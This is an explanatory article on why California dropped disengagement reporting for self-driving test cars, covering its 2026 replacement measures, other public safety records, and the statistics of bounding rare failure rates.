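Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles, Company A mostly in the suburbs and Company B mostly downtown. Company B's cars disengage half as often as Company A's both on easy suburban roads and downtown.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban miles | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| Suburban disengagements | 9 | 1 |
| Downtown miles | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Downtown disengagements | 20 | 80 |
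| Miles per disengagement, overall | 3,448 | 1,235 |

Company A appears almost three times as good, although its cars do worse on both kinds of road.

Cautious test drivers can reverse a ranking based on miles per disengagement, even when the routes are identical. Suppose two companies each test their cars for 100,000 miles. Company A's software makes 40 errors that require a takeover, and its drivers take over only for those. Company B's software makes 20 such errors, but its drivers also take over on 60 other occasions when the car would have coped. Company A then averages 2,500 miles per disengagement and Company B averages 1,250.

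If Company B replays its 80 takeovers in simulation and reports only the 20 in which the car would have gone wrong, its average rises to 5,000 miles, twice Company A's, without any change to the car. The Robot Report says this could happen because companies decided for themselves what counted. Some might report a takeover that a simulation showed to be unnecessary, while others might not.

One company's trend over time is also hard to interpret. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that disengagements may become rarer simply because drivers come to trust the car, and that the threshold for automatic disengagements may change. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. That could mean worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers, and the totals are not enough to tell which.

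*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched disengagement reports from 2015 to 2019 with crash reports and found that some disengagements mentioned in the crash reports were missing from the companies' annual filings.

### What the stated causes show

Researchers have tried to learn more from the causes described in disengagement reports. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, found that humans were more likely than the system to initiate a disengagement. System-initiated disengagements were mainly caused by planning problems and hardware or software faults. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), apparently summarizing the same work, gives the share of planning problems as 41%, but includes errors in locating the car in that category.

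U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used a language model to sort the disengagement descriptions. Localization accounted for 9% of disengagements and causes outside the driving system for 1%. The most common specific causes included wrong predictions of what other road users would do and inaccurate object detection.

Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, grouped 6,584 disengagement reports from 2023. In 1,926 of them (29%), the system made an incorrect prediction that led to an unsatisfactory plan. The reports contained only 312 different descriptions, each used about 21 times on average. An earlier study that Ward summarizes tried to recreate reported situations as virtual tests, but many reports contained too little information.

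#### Perception

The share of disengagements due to perception is especially uncertain. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, by the law firm Fenwick, found that "perception discrepancy" was the most common stated reason but had no clear, shared meaning. Several companies used it for a failure to detect an object correctly, while Valeo called a similar error "false detection of object".

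A company may also record a perception error as a planning failure if bad sensor data made the car choose a bad path. The percentage of disengagements attributed to perception therefore depends partly on how each company's engineers separated the two categories.

#### Intersections

The reports cannot reliably show what share of disengagements happened at intersections, because the form recorded only the type of road, such as a street, freeway or parking facility. Boggs and colleagues found that disengagements on streets and roads were more likely to come from the system, but streets include long stretches without intersections. Ward's list of 30 common words from the disengagement descriptions also does not include "intersection".

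Ward's word counts contain slight evidence of hesitation. Across the 312 descriptions, "pedal" occurs 101 times, "accelerator" 65 times and "brake" 36 times. "Increase" also occurs 65 times, which suggests that many descriptions involve a test driver pressing the accelerator to speed the car up, as a supervising driver would to end a needless wait. The descriptions are distinct wordings, possibly from a single company's template, so the counts do not show how many disengagements involved hesitation.

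### Why a frozen driverless car did not count

Suppose a driverless car stops at a dark traffic signal, waits ten minutes for a remote assistant and then crosses. The car does all the driving and never leaves automated mode, so there is no disengagement. If a test driver had tapped the accelerator after two seconds, that could have counted as a disengagement and worsened the company's average, even though the wait would have been far less disruptive.

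Driverless test cars supplied 3.3 million of the 9.1 million test miles in the year to November 2023, or 36%, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024). These miles could raise a company's average miles per disengagement even if the cars often got stuck. One of Cruise's driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco that year, but the company reported no disengagements. The Robot Report said it was unclear why.

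Passenger services under deployment permits were exempt from disengagement reporting. The California Legislature's *AB3061*, a bill in the 2023–24 session, would have required companies to report disengagements, collisions and traffic violations by deployed cars starting in July 2025. That requirement never took effect, and the DMV still described deployed cars as exempt in February 2026.

### The rules of April 2026

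The new rules took effect on April 28, 2026. The California DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that it had removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies instead report performance-relevant system failures, vehicle immobilizations and hard braking. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out which reports each type of permit requires.

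| Permit | System failures | Immobilizations | Hard braking | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Yes | No | Yes | Monthly |
| Driverless testing | No | Yes | Yes | Monthly |
| Deployment | Level 3 only | Levels 4 and 5 | No | Quarterly |

All permit holders must also report collisions and miles driven.

#### Performance-relevant system failures

The California DMV regulation *Express Terms* defines a performance-relevant system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The malfunction can be in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, and degraded performance also counts as a malfunction. During testing, the company reports a failure only if the test driver took over in response to it.

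The report gives the time, the coordinates and a plain-language account of the cause, such as software, hardware, weather or another road user. Companies must report every such failure, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened, so they cannot exclude takeovers as Company B did in the example.

It is unclear whether hesitation counts as degraded performance. If a car waits too long at a junction because a sensor has failed, the company should report the takeover. If nothing is broken and the planner is too cautious, one company might call that degraded performance and another normal operation. In a letter on the December 2025 draft, San Francisco's transport agency called the term "degraded performance" "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than "disengagement" (SFMTA (2025)).

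#### Vehicle immobilizations

A vehicle immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active travel lane on a public road and cannot continue, so a human has to drive it, at the scene or remotely. The regulation sets no minimum duration for the stop.

Immobilization reports contain much of what disengagement reports lacked. According to California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025), companies state how long the car stood still, what they tried before a human drove it, and how it left the lane. They also state whether it was on rail tracks, blocked an emergency vehicle or station, interfered with an emergency scene, or was within 50 metres of another immobilized car from the same company. The distance item would help identify lines of stuck robotaxis like those in the San Francisco blackout.

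Coordinates have four decimal places, which locate a car to within about 10 metres. That is precise enough to identify the intersection, but may not show whether the car was at the stop line or in the middle of the intersection. A draft that was later dropped appears to have kept disengagement reporting and added the distance in feet to the nearest intersection.

The main weakness of the DMV's definition of an immobilization is that it requires a human to drive the car. More than 96% of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo's cars made during the blackout ended with the car driving on by itself, so those stops would not count. An evening of long delays across the city could therefore appear in the DMV's data as about 62 events, one for each time staff or tow trucks retrieved a car.

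SFMTA had warned in its letter that a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for a remote assistant without the company considering it unable to continue. The agency also objected that companies could decide for themselves what made a lane "active" and whether their cars were interfering with an emergency scene.

The reporting template adds some doubt about which events count as immobilizations. One of its options for how the car left the lane is "moved by command issued by the remote assistant", but in that case nobody drove the car, so by the definition there was no immobilization to report.

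#### Hard braking

A company must report a braking event if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The rule applies only to driving under a test permit on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Braking at 5 metres per second squared for half a second slows the car by only 2.5 metres per second, so the car must brake slightly harder or longer than that to meet both conditions.

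California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) has a field for the type of object that triggered the braking. Under the regulation, the possible answers include "no recognized object", which could help identify phantom objects and other perception errors.

Most hesitation involves no hard braking. A car that slows from 35 mph at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes nearly eight seconds to stop and stays well below the threshold, and a car that fails to move off does not brake at all. SFMTA also noted that almost no San Francisco streets other than freeways have a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so the city with the most testing may produce hardly any braking reports.

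#### Start dates and publication

Collision reporting began as soon as the new rules took effect, and monthly reporting of the other measures began 120 days later, on August 26, 2026. The first quarterly reports were due by September 30. In its *New Public Comment Letter on revised AV Rules*, the industry group SVLG had asked for at least six months between the final templates and the start of data collection.

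The last disengagement reports cover driving up to November 30, 2025. Monthly reporting starts nearly nine months later, so takeovers between those dates may never appear in a state count.

The new reporting sections for test vehicles require companies to send files to the DMV but do not require the DMV to publish them. SFMTA listed a shift away from public data among its concerns. If outsiders see only totals, they cannot match a stop to an intersection, a power cut or a fire call. Companies may also omit the time, place and vehicle number of immobilizations involving privately owned cars.

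### The dispute over precautionary takeovers

The industry argues that disengagement reports mixed dangerous failures with harmless events. According to the DMV, companies and other commenters said a narrower measure would spare companies the burden of reporting routine deactivations and focus attention on safety. The ranking also created a bad incentive, because a company could improve its position by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over.

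The incentive problem is serious because a test driver should take over when in doubt. But the DMV describes the old rule too broadly, as a duty to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The rule covered only detected failures and takeovers required for safety. Some of the unnecessary reports resulted from how companies applied it.

Precautionary takeovers were also useful because they marked moments when a trained person judged that the car was about to do something wrong or was taking too long. One study that Ward cites found that test drivers started 80% of disengagements, because they were uncomfortable with a manoeuvre or did not trust the car enough. Some of those judgements were surely mistaken, but the others could reveal a weakness before it caused a crash.

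*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a cleaned dataset of the old disengagement records, with event times for individual vehicles at four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. Researchers can use it to study whether the same cars disengage less often as testing continues, without ranking the companies against each other.

The old reports deserved much of the criticism, but the DMV could have fixed several of their faults. The dropped draft would have required companies to report monthly and choose a primary cause from a fixed list, with separate entries for perception, prediction and planning. Test drivers' caution would still have distorted comparisons between companies. But the monthly reports would have been more useful for research on hesitation than a measure that counts takeovers only when something malfunctioned.

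### What other records reveal

Four other public records cover parts of the problem, and each captures a different kind of event.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| State utilities commission data | Long stops by cars in passenger service | Short delays, and often whether a stop was necessary |
| Federal crash reports | Crashes after a car stops or moves too soon | Delays without a crash |
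| Police notices of noncompliance | Traffic violations that an officer observed | Lawful but needless waits |
| Recalls | The cause of a safety defect and its fix | Failures that nobody treats as a safety defect |

The DMV's new rules do not change what the state utilities commission (CPUC) requires of robotaxi services, according to Inside Global Tech. The CPUC's definition of a stopped car is more useful than the DMV's for studying hesitation, because it can include a car that later drives on by itself. The commission also publishes quarterly collision data, which third-party sites such as Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* use to map collisions.

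A 2021 NHTSA order, amended in 2025, requires companies to report more serious crashes within five days and others monthly. California now requires the same reports for crashes in the state, and will continue to even if NHTSA rescinds the order. After a collision, the DMV can also ask for sensor data from the preceding 30 seconds, including video showing which objects the car was tracking. This data could help distinguish a perception error from a planning error. But the federal order doesn't cover a car that blocks an intersection for ten minutes without a crash.

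Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a self-driving car apparently breaking a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. These notices are better suited to cars that go when they should wait, for example at a red light, because they can cover a stopped car only if the stop itself breaks a law.

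The number of notices will also depend on how much work each one takes officers. SFMTA complained that the form relied mainly on a written narrative and might force officers to return to the station to complete it. The agency had also asked that companies report citations from red-light and speed cameras, but it found no such requirement in the revised draft. A low count could therefore mean few violations, few officers watching, or little time for paperwork.

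Recalls give the best explanations of individual failures, such as cars moving too soon around school buses. But recalls occur only after a company or regulator has identified a safety defect, and they cannot be used to calculate how often cars hesitate.

#### Germany's approach

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a human who can intervene remotely. The vehicle's owner must store detailed data when the supervisor intervenes, and when there is an accident, near miss, unplanned evasive manoeuvre or disruption to operation. The data include the times when the supervisor approved an alternative manoeuvre, and network conditions such as delay and bandwidth.

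A record of this kind would help investigators determine whether a car stood still during a blackout because it requested help late, the reply took a long time or the network delayed the reply. But the German law concerns storage and access by the authorities, so it does not give the public a regular count as California's old reports did.

### How many miles it takes

Even with perfect reporting, a short test cannot show that a rare event is rare enough. Suppose events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is:

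P(no events) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A company that reports no disengagements in 10,000 miles has shown only that its true disengagement rate is probably below one per 3,300 miles. A single disengagement in n miles raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND applied this calculation to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, the fleet must drive this far without a death:

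n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, but the calculation also requires that nobody died in a crash involving the cars.

California requires at least 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before a company can deploy ordinary cars, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If there are no deaths in 50,000 miles, the upper bound on the death rate is still about 5,500 times the human rate. If there are no immobilizations over the same distance, the upper bound on the immobilization rate is one per 16,700 miles, which is more informative.

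#### Why immobilizations are easier to measure

The precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of events. With k independent events, the 95% margin is roughly:

relative margin = 1.96 / √k

Estimating a rate to within 20% requires about 96 events. If deaths occurred as often as they do with human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. If cars became immobilized at a hypothetical rate of once every 50,000 miles, the fleet would record 96 immobilizations in 4.8 million miles. A service giving 500,000 rides a week, averaging five miles each, would cover that distance in about two weeks.

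However, immobilizations are not always independent. If they came in groups of ten, as they might during power cuts, the same precision would require about 96 groups, or 48 million miles. The 62 retrievals during the San Francisco blackout are therefore much weaker evidence about the usual rate than 62 separate failures on ordinary days would be.

Estimating how often cars freeze in a particular unfamiliar scene is even harder. If a scene turns up once per million miles and the car freezes in 1% of encounters, there is one freeze every 100 million miles. Estimating that rate to within 20% would take 9.6 billion miles of driving.

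Counting successful encounters helps estimate how often cars freeze. A fleet that met the scene 270 times without freezing could put the upper bound at 3/270, or about 1.1% per encounter. Waymo could count the dark signals its cars crossed during the blackout, but California requires only total miles in its new reports, with no breakdown by city or type of scene.
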